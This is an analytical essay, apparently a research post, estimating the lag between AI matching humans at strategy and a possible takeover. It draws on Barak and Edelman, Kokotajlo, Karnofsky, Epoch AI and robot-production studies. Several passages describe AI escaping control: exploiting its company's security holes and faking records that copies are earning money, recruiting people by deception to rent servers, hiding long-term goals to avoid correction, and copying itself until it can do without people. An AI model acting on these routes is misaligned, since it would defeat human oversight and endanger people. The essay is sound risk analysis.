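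Developers might have little commercial reason to make AI better at strategy. *Maybe we could call this something like "Strategic Determinism"*, a comment from the same forum, argues that a highly trained coding system would gain little from being a great strategist, because its hardest problems are narrower, such as keeping track of a large codebase. Such systems could earn a fortune while being "very stupid in important ways". But companies would also pay well for a good artificial manager or negotiator, and a company with thousands of automated researchers could assign some of them to build one.

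AI research will therefore probably improve strategy more slowly than it improves coding or mathematics. Nobody has measured how much live experience a strategist needs, so it is unclear how much more slowly. If AI needs a lot, an explosion in research ability could end before AI reaches the human level in strategy, and danger might follow only slowly after that. If it needs little, AI could go from mediocre to superhuman in strategy within months.

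### If automated research comes first

Current evidence suggests that AI will match human researchers before it matches human strategists. AI already does a large share of the work at leading laboratories, while the businesses it runs alone in Make Me a Million-Bench lose money. If AI does match researchers first, the point of no return could come before it reaches the human level in strategy.

A company might, for example, hand its research to AI systems that are superb engineers but naive about politics, and whose goals are subtly wrong. These systems train a more capable generation, which trains another, and each generation is harder for the staff to understand. None of the early systems could outwit the company's managers. But if later systems inherit the wrong goals, they could become superhuman strategists hostile to human interests, and by then they might control the company's computers.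 Lifland and colleagues fear this outcome because they think companies are not on track to give a superhuman AI researcher the right goals, and that using a misaligned one to improve AI would leave humanity in an extremely bad position.

Oversight may already be weakening. OpenAI expects the main methods of checking models' goals to keep getting less reliable as loss falls, and expects models to get better at recognising when people are testing them. It also thinks safety research is unlikely to keep up with the fastest pretraining progress that AI could make possible.

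If people could still notice the flaw and switch the systems off after the company handed over the research, humanity would not yet have passed the point of no return, and a politically naive AI would be poorly placed to talk them out of it. OpenAI did pause some of its training after a July 2026 hacking incident involving AI agents and the AI platform Hugging Face. But competition could make people unwilling to stop even if the AI did nothing to resist. The Indian Express reports that when Anthropic's chief executive called for all leading laboratories to slow down, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the idea, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it.

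The sooner a takeover becomes possible after strategic parity, the earlier a government would have to begin imposing a halt. If a takeover became possible six months after parity and a halt took nine months to impose, the government would have to begin three months before parity. The AI would then be an outstanding researcher but would still lose money running a shop, and many officials might see no emergency. Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027, and Mowshowitz quotes him as worrying that humanity could lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. Mowshowitz thinks humanity is unlikely to pass the point of no return in 2027, but considers it a realistic possibility.

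If people made the decisive mistake after AI had automated research but before it matched humans in strategy, the lower bound would hold for the takeover but not for the point of no return. A large share of the total risk could then fall between the two AI milestones, even if they were only a few months apart.

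## Whether better strategy defeats people who have AI tools

An AI agent that became a better strategist than any human group would still face people with AI tools of their own. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that the agent would probably not defeat those people. If they are right, danger need not follow soon after AI matches humans at strategy, and may not follow at all.

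### The engineer and the chief executive

Barak and Edelman divide work by how soon people can judge it. An engineer can test a program or a bridge design before anyone relies on it, but nobody can be confident about a company's ten-year strategy until the company has tried it. "Short-term AI" does only work that people can judge straight away, such as driving a car or trading shares, but it can still be very capable. "Long-term AI" pursues goals that take years and involve many other people, such as taking over the world.

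Barak and Edelman are willing to assume that somebody will build a powerful AI with long-term goals. They doubt a stronger hypothesis, that only AI with long-term goals will be powerful in several key domains. If that were true, a country or company that used only AI with short-term goals would be at a severe disadvantage. They think humanity could lose control only if this hypothesis held, because a hostile AI would have to overpower the people of its own time, who would have AI engineers and AI advisers, rather than the people of 2022.

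They mainly argue that extra skill helps less the further ahead a plan reaches. Weather forecasters with supercomputers easily beat rules of thumb for the next few days, but for a date months away they do little better than the seasonal average. Economies and political systems are hard to predict for similar reasons, since they contain huge numbers of people who react to one another.

In a simple model of this effect, the errors in a forecast double every month. A strategist whose picture of the present is k times as accurate as a rival's can forecast log₂(k) months further ahead. Ten times the accuracy adds about 3.3 months, and a thousand times adds only about ten.

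Barak and Edelman therefore expect AI to have a much larger advantage over people as an engineer than as a chief executive. They imagine two companies, one run entirely by AI and the other run by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. An AI adviser can explain a proposal, such as selling a product at a loss to win market share, in terms that a person can check. The AI chief executive has an edge only through strategies too complicated to explain, like a queen sacrifice in chess that a player can justify only by working through an enormous tree of possible replies. Barak and Edelman see almost no evidence that such strategies work outside games, and they doubt that a sensible board would follow one blindly.

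One reader of Barak and Edelman's essay objected that scientists make long-term plans too. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, long before anyone knew it would work. Grigori Perelman later turned the outline into a proof. The reader added that many chief executives think mostly about the next quarter.

### Cognitive scores and pay in Sweden

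Barak and Edelman cite figures on Swedish men from Dal Bó and colleagues to support the claim that leadership depends less on raw intelligence. The table gives the men's scores on army entrance tests, in standard deviations above the average.

| Occupation | Cognitive score | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Mayors | +0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | +0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | +0.4 | 675 |
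| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | +0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | +0.85 | 1,926 |
| Doctors | +1.2 | 640 |
| Lawyers and judges | +0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | +1.0 | 530 |
| Political scientists | +0.9 | 513 |

Doctors have the highest scores, but the heads of large companies earn three times as much. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the average, but none of these groups scores close to that.

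Exceptional ability could still be very useful to leaders, even though the figures show that people can reach the top without exceptional test scores. Leaders need many qualities, and people who are outstanding overall are usually less extreme in each one. Suppose that success depends equally on twelve unrelated traits, including intelligence, and that successful leaders are three standard deviations above average in the total. Their intelligence would then average only 3/√12, or about 0.87, standard deviations above the mean, almost exactly the figure for heads of large companies. An AI that matched them in the other eleven traits but was ten standard deviations above the mean in intelligence would have a total about 5.6 standard deviations above average, compared with their three.

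Among chief executives, the average score also rises with company size. This counts slightly against the argument, since running a larger company presumably involves more people and longer plans.

Barak and Edelman argue that companies pay chief executives so much that they would surely hire cleverer ones if cleverness helped. But companies can hire only people who exist, and none of them can read every document in the firm overnight.

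### Strategy without distant prediction

Reacting sooner can work just as well as seeing further ahead, which is how the argument about forecasting assumes a strategist wins. If forecast errors double every month, they grow eightfold between revisions for a board that revises its plan once a quarter, but by less than a fifth for an agent that revises its plan every week. The agent could do better than the board without foreseeing anything the board cannot. Short-term AI would help the board keep up only if the directors were willing to change course as quickly as their tools advised.

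Small advantages can also accumulate over periods that nobody can forecast, so in this respect a longer contest favours the better strategist. An investor who earns 15% a year instead of 10% will have about 2.4 times as much money after 20 years, without having predicted anything about the twentieth year.

Another method is to try many things at once. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a LessWrong-style essay on AI and political power, argues that an AI could support many ambitious people, put more effort into those who made progress, and wait for a crisis. Lenin, for example, failed for years before he got his opportunity in a war. This is the essay's reply to the objection that there is "mostly an efficient market for power", in which people notice a new trick and push back.

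But spreading the effort also raises the risk of exposure. If each of a hundred protégés had a 2% chance of gaining supreme power in some country, there would be an 87% chance that at least one succeeded. But if each also had a 5% chance of exposing the scheme, at least one almost certainly would. The method suits an AI whose help looks innocent, such as a political adviser that many candidates already use openly.

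Barak and Edelman are especially sceptical about manipulation. They say that anyone who has tried to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy knows that superior intelligence helps only so much. But people do get bones from dogs, usually by offering them something better.

Coordination could matter more than any of this. Copies of one AI might share what each had learned and change plans the same afternoon, while managers at a human company would still be persuading their departments. AI engineers would make a human chief executive's departments faster, but the executive would still have to settle disputes between the people who ran them.

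### What longer tasks have changed

Barak and Edelman had another reason to expect short-term AI to do most of the useful work. In reinforcement learning, an agent rewarded only at the end of a long task may almost never get the reward. If each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, the agent will finish a 100-step task 37% of the time, but a 1,000-step task only about once in 23,000 attempts. Games avoid some of this difficulty because a program can return to an earlier position and try again, which nobody can do in real life.

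Developers have got further with long tasks than this calculation might suggest. The best public models now complete about half of METR's 27-hour tasks. One likely reason is that a capable agent can notice and undo mistakes, so fewer of them make the task fail. James Tillman (2026), writing for Forethought, reports that some models keep improving when they use far more computing power on a task than they used on any task in training. Training on tasks of moderate length may therefore produce agents that can handle longer ones.

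But most of METR's tasks involve software, which Barak and Edelman count as short-term work no matter how many hours it takes. Their prediction that AI would make a better engineer than chief executive has held up well so far, since AI is already much better at technical research than at running a business. This could be because intelligence helps less in business, as they believe, or because technical work is easier to train for, in which case the gap may not last.

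Barak and Edelman also expected that training an AI on short tasks would give it short-term goals. GPT-3, an early language model, learned by predicting one small piece of text at a time. If its goal had been to predict well on average over a whole page, it could have written "blah" again and again, because the next "blah" is easy to predict after ten or so repetitions, but it doesn't do this. However, an AI that acquired a long-term goal might do well on short tasks to avoid correction, and Barak and Edelman concede in a footnote that long-term goals could arise by accident.

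Training on longer tasks weakens their case further. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* cites an early 2024 estimate of a 20% to 25% chance that such training would be a catastrophic problem. The worry is that rewarding AI for results in long tasks that influence the world will select for agents with bad goals.

### Chess players with computers

Chess offers some evidence about what people add to a capable machine. After losing to the computer Deep Blue, the world champion Garry Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which a person and a program play together against another such pair. Years later, he told Verdict that "human-machine collaboration is the future".

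According to Barak and Edelman, teams of people and chess programs consistently beat programs playing alone during the 1990s and 2000s. They found no major tournament for such teams since DeepMind's self-taught program AlphaZero arrived and chess programs then improved greatly. They presume that the human players would now be unnecessary.

The best chess programs are far stronger than any human player. Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* gives the highest rating any person has achieved as 2882, by Magnus Carlsen, and puts the best programs above 3600. A player rated D points below an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)) points per game, counting a draw as half a point. With a gap of 718, that is about 1.6 points from a hundred games. The comparison is rough because people and programs mostly earn their ratings in separate competitions.

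A person with a top chess program doesn't have to lose to another top program, because they can play whatever their own program recommends, but they no longer have any good reason to overrule it. Always following the program is safe in chess, since it has no aims beyond the game. But a government that never overruled its AI adviser would have given up control of its strategy, like the board that blindly followed an AI chief executive. If AI strategists improve as chess programs did, people will be able to keep up only by relying on AI that they have good reason to trust.

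### Barak's later position

Barak has since come to rely on this kind of AI. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), he expected AI to reach "AGI level" in technical ability within two to four years. He argued that humanity could survive a superintelligence with bad goals, depending on how powerful it is relative to everyone else. His example was North Korea, which might have ruled the world 200 years ago with its current weapons, including more than 50 nuclear bombs, but is poor and isolated in the modern world.

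Barak measures the balance roughly in computing power. Today, police forces and armies have far more resources than criminals and terrorists, and he thinks the same balance could hold if defenders had much more AI than attackers. He accepts that a lone superintelligence that wanted to destroy humanity would succeed. He also suggests that greater intelligence would often have helped defenders most. It might even have prevented some attacks, such as Pearl Harbor and 9/11, by showing the attackers that they would not achieve their aims.

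This argument requires much more than the 2022 essay's did. The defenders are now superintelligent AI systems with good goals, and there must be enough of them to outweigh the bad ones. Several companies could fail at once if they trained their models in similar ways and made the same mistake. Defenders must also be able to stop each dangerous technology in time, and an engineered disease may be much easier to release than to contain. Barak replies that AI working for defenders would discover such dangers first, which would give people time to prepare.

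In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026), he reported that models did not show very significant scheming or collusion, so people could use models to monitor other models. He called this perhaps the most important good news on AI safety so far. But he warned that if models did start to scheme, it would be hard even to measure how well their goals matched what people wanted. He also saw no sign that governments were getting ready.

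### How much better strategy is worth

Ozzie Gooen, who raised the example of the harmless agent on a laptop in reply to Weinstein-Raun, builds tools for forecasting and decision-making. Gooen also expects strategic AI to have only a limited advantage at first, but for simpler reasons. In *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, Gooen (2025) guesses that improving an organisation's overall strategy by 20% might raise its profits by only 0.5%. Many organisations succeed because they have a monopoly or get a long list of details right. Conventional wisdom is often decent, and when leaders make terrible decisions, somebody has usually already recommended the right course. The cause is more often stubbornness or a conflict of interest than a lack of intelligence.

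Gooen also expects people to take years to trust AI advice. Good forecasters are already available, but few decision-makers pay much attention to them. AI strategists would probably start out mediocre and improve gradually, and people would learn along the way how far to rely on them.

These are good reasons to expect modest gains from better analysis. But Gooen is mainly describing AI that gives advice, whereas Weinstein-Raun's strategic capacity includes persuasion, delegation and building coalitions. An agent good at those things could get stubborn people to act on its plans, which Gooen's ignored experts fail to do. Its advantage might also compound. In a comment on the same essay, Gooen guesses that a firm with a 10% better strategist might become 5% more effective annually, which would make it about 2.7 times as effective after 20 years.

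### Whether people can copy the AI

People would be safer still if they could copy whatever worked for a hostile AI. Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, named this idea after a proof about games. In some symmetrical games where an extra move can never hurt, the second player cannot have a guaranteed way to win. If one existed, the first player could make any move and then use the same method. Both players would be certain to win, which is impossible.

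If a hostile AI began with 1% of the world's resources and people copied its methods perfectly, both sides would grow at the same rate and the AI would stay at 1%. The real world is less symmetrical. If the AI's resources grew by 30% a year and everyone else's by 10%, the AI would hold more than half of the world's resources after about 28 years. How well people could copy the AI's methods depends on several conditions.

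To compete with an AI that is better at strategy, people need AI tools of similar ability whose goals they can trust. They also have to be able to tell those tools what they want. People who want a free and pleasant society would struggle to specify it, whereas an AI whose goal is to make as much money as possible has a clear target. Some of the best strategies may be too complex for people to understand, so they would have to approve them on trust or not use them.

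Some methods an AI could use against people would also be useless to people fighting back. They could not answer an engineered plague with another plague, because diseases don't affect computers. And if a surprise attack won immediately, nobody would have time to copy it. People might have done better to strike first, but only if they had known they had an enemy.

Most of these conditions look achievable in ordinary competition, such as trading or designing better products. Companies already sell similar AI models to anyone who can pay, so if an AI found a profitable strategy, others would soon copy it. A secret attempt to seize power would be much harder to copy.

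### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Small groups with modest advantages have sometimes beaten far larger opponents before those opponents could adapt. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) uses three such cases to argue that an AI would not need godlike powers to take over.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He took the Aztec emperor hostage, then defeated and absorbed a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him. The Aztecs drove him out of their capital, but he returned and captured the city in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies. Francisco Pizarro began the conquest of the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Between 1506 and 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European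 soldiers, and sometimes against enemies who had more cannons.

The invaders had better weapons, but Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with the same equipment would have conquered Mexico. He attributes the rest of the invaders' advantage to strategic and diplomatic skill, which the Spanish and Portuguese had gained from earlier conquests. Cortés knew little about Mexico when he arrived and planned as he went. His success counts against Barak and Edelman's argument, because he achieved it without being able to predict distant events.

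In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk from later in 2020, Kokotajlo describes conquest as largely diplomatic. Each victory brings the conqueror new allies who help win the next one, so the conqueror doesn't have to start out stronger than everyone else combined. In the same way, people who followed an AI's advice might defeat those who didn't, and find at the end that the AI was in charge.

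Matthew Barnett replied that disease was the main reason the conquests in the Americas succeeded. Smallpox had killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, which led to a civil war, and Barnett cites estimates that it killed 60% to 90% of the Incas within a few years. Kokotajlo answered that even a tenth of the empire's people far outnumbered Pizarro's men, and that disease did not help Afonso at all. But a country that loses nine tenths of its people may lose much more than nine tenths of its strength, because its government and army can collapse. Barnett also thought Afonso's success was less remarkable because he mostly took trading ports. Kokotajlo first cautioned that such conquests might require a period of chaos, but withdrew that caveat after reading three history books.

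Other readers of the talk stressed the role of local people, many of whom already wanted allies against the Aztecs. The Spanish also ruled at first largely through existing local leaders. On this view, Cortés joined a struggle that was already under way, which makes his own achievement smaller. This is little comfort about AI, though, because a hostile AI could also find people who wanted help against their rivals.

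Conquests also tend to stop. One reader noted that premodern empires rarely exceeded about 60 million people, and that the Mongol empire, which did, soon split in a war of succession. Distance and disloyal governors make a large empire hard to hold together. An AI that could put loyal copies of itself in charge of every province would have less trouble with both problems.

The Spanish conquests may differ most from an AI takeover in how quickly the defenders could learn. The Aztecs had never seen horses or steel, and they had about two years to adapt. People facing a hostile AI would already know a great deal about AI and might have systems nearly as good. Japan, which had decades to copy Western weapons and industry in the nineteenth century, kept its independence. The Incas also learned, and under Manco Inca, a former Spanish puppet ruler, they wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements.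 But by then the Spanish held the capital, and the Incas could not retake it.

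## How long a superior AI would need to gain real power

Cortés needed tens of thousands of local allies because he had brought only about 500 men. An AI agent with enough computers might be able to supply its own workers by copying software. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues that AI systems no more capable than people could defeat all of humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together.

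If Karnofsky is right, the lag could be short even without an intelligence explosion, because an agent that had just reached the human level would only have to copy itself, without improving, to become dangerous.

### How many copies there could be

Training an AI system takes far more computing than running it, so a company that has just trained one already has the computers to run a huge number of copies. Karnofsky starts from a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and assumes that human-level AI takes 10^30 calculations to train and 10^14 calculations a second to run. The training computation would then pay for

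10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds of work, or about 300 million years.

The company could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. That is about 6% of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves. If the training run took only three months, the same machines could run over a billion copies at once.

These figures were for AI in about 2036. Epoch AI has since published estimates that allow a similar calculation for 2026. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, from October 2025, estimates that OpenAI's models produce about 19 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. People think at about 240,000 tokens per working day, but GPT-5 used between 800,000 and 8 million tokens on software tasks that would take a person a day. Depending on which of these numbers is the right divisor, OpenAI had the equivalent of 2.4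 million to 80 million workers. Epoch AI's own estimate is 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million.

That estimate covers only the chips that answered customers' requests, equivalent to about 480,000 Nvidia H100s. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s for all purposes by December 2025. If all of them ran digital workers, the estimate would rise from 7 million to about 25 million. If OpenAI's capacity then grew 3.4-fold during 2026, the worldwide yearly rate in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), the total would be about 86 million by the end of the year. The 90% interval, scaled the same way, would run from 5 million to 3.7 billion.

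The calculation assumes that OpenAI stops training models and serving customers, that its newest model costs no more to run than GPT-5 and uses the same number of tokens for a day's work, and that the model can do anything a person can do at a computer. The last assumption is false today, so 86 million is the number of workers the machines could support if a human-level agent existed.

The number of AI agents that could run at once also depends on how much background each one needs. At the end of 2025, the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips, which made up roughly 40% of all AI computing power, could produce about 20 billion tokens a second if each request came with 8,000 tokens of background, but only 500 million with 128,000 tokens. At 35 tokens a second per agent, that is enough for 570 million agents with the shorter background and 14 million with the longer one. An agent that has to remember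 two years of negotiations is much closer to the longer one, so the largest estimates probably don't apply to strategic work.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (iXBT, 2026) adds that a leading Nvidia system achieved only about half its calculated output in a test, and that Epoch AI expects growth to slow. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, puts the upper bound on the number of agents the world could soon run at nearly 2 billion, but this assumes they use cheap models, which are less likely to be good strategists.

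One company's computers could plausibly support tens of millions of human-level agents. That is many more than the 2.1 million staff of the world's largest employer, but far fewer than the world's five billion or so people of working age. At 3.4-fold growth a year, it would take a little over three years to get from 86 million agents to five billion.

### From many copies to control

All these workers would be running on computers that people could switch off, so Karnofsky thinks they would need a headquarters where they could run servers safely. They might use honest promises, threats and deception to recruit people to rent one for them. Or they might find security holes in their own company's systems and make it look as though every copy were earning money for the company. Once they had a safe place, they could buy more computers, design weapons and become dangerous enough that governments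 would hesitate to attack.

Karnofsky thinks the danger might be greater in some ways if people ran only a few human-level agents, because a single agent that escaped would find spare computers everywhere and little competition for them. Palisade Research similarly believes that agents only slightly better than people at strategy could use spare computing power to grow into an overpowering bureaucracy.

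Karnofsky assumes that the agents want to overthrow humanity and cooperate with each other to do so. One reader asked why they would, since even a small difference in goals might set two powerful systems against each other. Karnofsky replied that the question was outside the scope of his essay and had no clear answer, but that systems built in very similar ways might well find it easier to cooperate with each other than with humans. The assumption is much more plausible for copies of one model than for all the world's AI systems, so the relevant number of agents is probably closer to what one company can run than to the world total.

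### Why people don't take over the world

No individual human has taken over the world, so Karnofsky's argument has to explain why an AI with human-level ability could. *How dangerous is human-level AI?*, a post on LessWrong, lists the reasons no human has done this and discusses whether each would also stop an AI.

Many people don't want to rule the world, and ambition exhausts those who do. An AI wouldn't necessarily get tired or care about other people's wishes. But it could still decide that seeking power was too risky, as Carlsmith's framework allows. The post describes an AI that wants paperclips and expects its engineers to shut it down at the end of the year. It might get more paperclips by running its one factory until then than by attempting a revolt that would probably fail.

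People are also fragile, and an accident can end the most brilliant career. An AI is at first even easier to get rid of, because its developers can just delete its files. Once it has copied itself to computers they don't know about, it becomes far harder to get rid of than any dictator.

Another obstacle is that other people have already taken most of the good opportunities. Anyone who finds a new one attracts imitators, has to share the gains with helpers, and may face higher taxes after becoming too rich. These limits would hold back an AI too. By the time one company has a human-level agent, others will probably have similar ones looking for the same opportunities. An agent with a long head start would have an easier time.

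People who are roughly equal in ability often do better by sharing power than by risking a fight for all of it. An AI in the same position would have trouble making such a bargain, because proposing it would reveal that the AI had thought about taking over, and neither side could easily check that the other meant to keep its word.

One reader commented on the role of luck, guessing that if you replayed Vladimir Putin's career a hundred times from the age of 30, he might become president only once. A lone AI would likewise meet a thousand small obstacles, and one of them would probably stop it. The reader added that if people built a thousand ambitious AI agents, one might succeed. If each had a one in a thousand chance, independent of the others, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 63%. But the chances would not be independent, because copies of one model share weaknesses and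 people who had caught the first agents would be watching for the rest.

Another commenter thought the main obstacle was that the job of dictator of the Earth doesn't exist. Rulers take over states that millions of people built over centuries, and they keep their power only while others believe in it. An AI would have no world government to take over, but it would need fewer people to believe in its power if its copies could do the work of officials and soldiers.

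Tiredness and death would limit an AI much less than they limit people, and luck would matter less if there were many separate attempts. Rivals and the lack of a world government would limit an AI nearly as much as they limit people. With these obstacles, a single human-level agent would be unlikely to take over quickly. The obstacles would be weaker against tens of millions of copies, because the copies would start with more workers than most countries have.

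### What an AI would still need people for

Even an AI that had outmanoeuvred every government would have to keep people alive until machines could run its power stations, replace its broken parts and make its chips.

Palisade estimates in its list that a hostile agent with human-level strategic ability would need people to do physical work for "a few months or years". During this time, the agent would try to prevent people from uniting against it, and people would happily build the machines that would replace them. The list includes no calculation for the estimate.

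An AI could take control years before it could do without human labor, because people could do the physical work for it. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes how AI might direct human workers even if no one seizes power. Workers would wear cameras and microphones, and AI would watch what they did and tell them how to do it better. Davidson and Hadshar guess that physical output could rise about tenfold. Better-directed workers would double it, better-run firms would triple it, and office workers who moved into manual jobs after losing theirs to AI would double it again.

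An AI that gave most of the world's workers their instructions would have great influence over the physical economy even before it had any robots. Workers could still strike, and engineers could cut the power to data centres. But they would have to know that something was wrong and act together while the AI was earning their employers record profits.

### How fast robots could replace workers

Companies made only about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026). Most buyers wanted them for research or marketing, because the robots could do little useful work. Denain and Rivière ask how fast production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual jobs and money were no obstacle.

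A new factory would take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts would be precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. Even if robot makers bought the entire world supply, they could build only about 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think production could certainly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

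Their estimate assumes that people run the expansion and leaves out robots that build other robots. Davidson and Hadshar study what happens once robots and AI can do every job in making robots, from mining to assembly. Then twice as many robots can build twice as many new ones, so the total keeps doubling.

They estimate the first doubling time in two ways. American manufacturers produce goods each year worth about half as much as their buildings and machines, so if all those goods were new buildings and machines, the stock would double in about two years. Better management might cut that to a year or less. They also estimate how long a robot would take to pay for itself. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, and twice as well as the average person, would produce six times as much, or $240,000 worth a year. If it cost $100,000,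 it would pay for itself in five months. But robot makers would also have to build new factories, and building them quickly is expensive. After adjusting for this and for cheap AI labour replacing paid engineers, they again get about a year.

Davidson and Hadshar present this as a rough research note, and it gives inconsistent estimates for the first doubling, about a year in the main text but a few years in one line of the appendix. Growth should then speed up, since manufacturers learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. If robots followed the pattern of the economy as a whole, their growth rate would double after every three doublings in their number. Davidson and Hadshar think the number of robots could eventually double in days or weeks, as populations of fruit flies and rats can.

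Together, these figures give a rough idea of how long an AI would depend on people. Suppose it needed 100 million robots to keep mines, power stations and chip factories going, and started with 100,000, which is more humanoids than anyone had built when Davidson and Hadshar were writing. The number of robots would have to double about ten times. If the first three doublings took a year each, the next three half a year each, and so on, reaching 100 million would take about 5.4 years. If the first doubling took three years and later ones sped up in the same way, it would take about 16 years. If companies had already built 10 million robots by the time of strategic parity, it would take just over three years at the faster rate.

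The 100 million figure is a guess, and other equipment could be a tighter limit than robots. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill point out in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that companies can train a new AI system in about three months but need years to build a new chip factory. An AI could run on existing chips for a while, but it would eventually need new ones.

Palisade's estimate of a "few months" therefore looks too short unless capable robots are already common when AI reaches parity, or AI quickly invents a much faster way to make things. An estimate of "years" fits the evidence well.

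### Weapons and experiments

An AI might not have to wait for an independent economy if it could develop a weapon powerful enough to make people obey. One critic of Karnofsky's argument doubts that intelligence would speed up weapons development much. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from first design to large-scale production. New weapons need special materials, factories and repeated tests, and even a superintelligence couldn't replace all the tests with simulations. One reader replied that a society of AI researchers would think and communicate far faster than a human one, which would speed up the exchange of ideas but not the building work.

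The F-35 may be a poor guide, because an attacker would choose weapons that are quick to make. Denain and Rivière note that production of small attack drones for the war in Ukraine began in workshops, without traditional factories, and rose to over 2 million a year.

*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an essay on how an actor could come to dominate the world, warns that even a devastating weapon may not be enough. The victims might retaliate, the secret might leak to rivals, and the weapon might not work in real conditions. The essay also points to the several years after the Second World War when only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Some American officers wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could reply in kind, but the United States never did. An actor with a temporary lead in weapons will therefore not necessarily use it, though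 an AI might lack the reluctance that held back American leaders.

### Whether slow adoption would delay an AI

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case for a long delay. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had rearranged their buildings and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to be slow to give AI jobs in which mistakes are dangerous. They distinguish an AI's abilities from its power to change the world, and argue that people can stop AI from gaining more power as its abilities grow.

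Adoption in 2026 has been faster in some ways than the comparison with electricity suggests. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that one in five American workers now delegates tasks to AI instead of to other people. Stewart reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled. The share of new mathematics papers acknowledging help from AI rose from 4% in April to 25% in August. Epoch AI's work on computing supply suggests that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, roughly three times as fast as the capacity to produce them. A shortage of chips may therefore limit the use of AI more than people's reluctance does, at least for a while.

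This is strong evidence against slow adoption where people only have to open a program and type. It is much weaker evidence about how soon people will give AI authority. A worker who asks AI for a draft still decides what to send, and a mathematician can check a proof. Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* describes a trial in which leading models reliably did well-defined parts of Epoch's own work but failed at the more open-ended parts, so they could not take over whole jobs. Those failures give an employer a good reason not to put such a system in charge.

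Some evidence also supports the distinction between ability and power. AI has become very good at hacking, but polls of American adults in June and September found no detectable increase in the share who had suffered a cyber incident. Three months is a short time, and most people with access to these models aren't criminals. Still, a dangerous ability can exist for a while without much visible effect.

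Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies best to an AI that has to wait for people to give it power. An agent seeking power could pose as a customer to rent computers, or bribe an official, without any company deciding to adopt it. But it could not speed up the construction of robot factories in the same way. Slow adoption should therefore delay an AI's physical independence more reliably than its political influence. If an AI company gives its own agents control of its computers, as competition in research encourages it to do, slow adoption everywhere else may not prevent those agents from escaping.

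### When no catastrophe follows

All of these are delays before a catastrophe, but no catastrophe need follow if either of Weinstein-Raun's safeguards, compatible goals or enforced limits, works. An agent with compatible goals could become far more powerful than any government without taking control against people's will. Limits are less certain protection because they have to hold for every such agent.

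Rival AI systems might also keep each other in check. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* argues that modern AI would probably take months or years to go from the human level to superintelligence, so no project would get far enough ahead of its rivals to dominate. Karnofsky objects that this balance would not protect people if all the systems wanted to get rid of them. It would help only if some powerful systems had a reason to defend people.

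It also becomes less stable when growth is fast. A six-month lead makes a country's robot economy about 1.4 times as large as its rival's if both economies double once a year, but 64 times as large if they double once a month. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, examine the case for weekly doubling and whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world.

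Someone who thinks humanity will probably survive can still expect that a catastrophe, if it happened, would come soon after parity. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the agents have compatible goals. If they don't, suppose there is a 40% chance that limits hold, and if limits fail, a 30% chance that rivals keep the agents in check for good. The chance of a catastrophe is then 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 21%. A catastrophe would be unlikely, even if any that did happen came within two years of parity.

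### Possible lags

The table measures lags from strategic parity and uses the robot calculations above. Nobody has a good estimate of how long a hostile agent would need to gain control of the people and organisations that matter most, so the faster cases assume it takes a year. The loss of control in the table may come well after the point of no return. "Deaths" means the deaths of most people.

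| Course of events | Assumptions | Lag to loss of control | Lag to deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeover with few robots | Millions of copies work together; the AI starts with 100,000 robots once in control and needs 100 million; the first doubling takes a year | 1 year | About 6 years |
| Fast takeover with slow factories | As above, but the first doubling takes three years | 1 year | About 17 years |
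| Fast takeover with many robots | Companies have already built 100 million capable robots, and the AI gains control of them | 1 year or less | Possibly almost as short |
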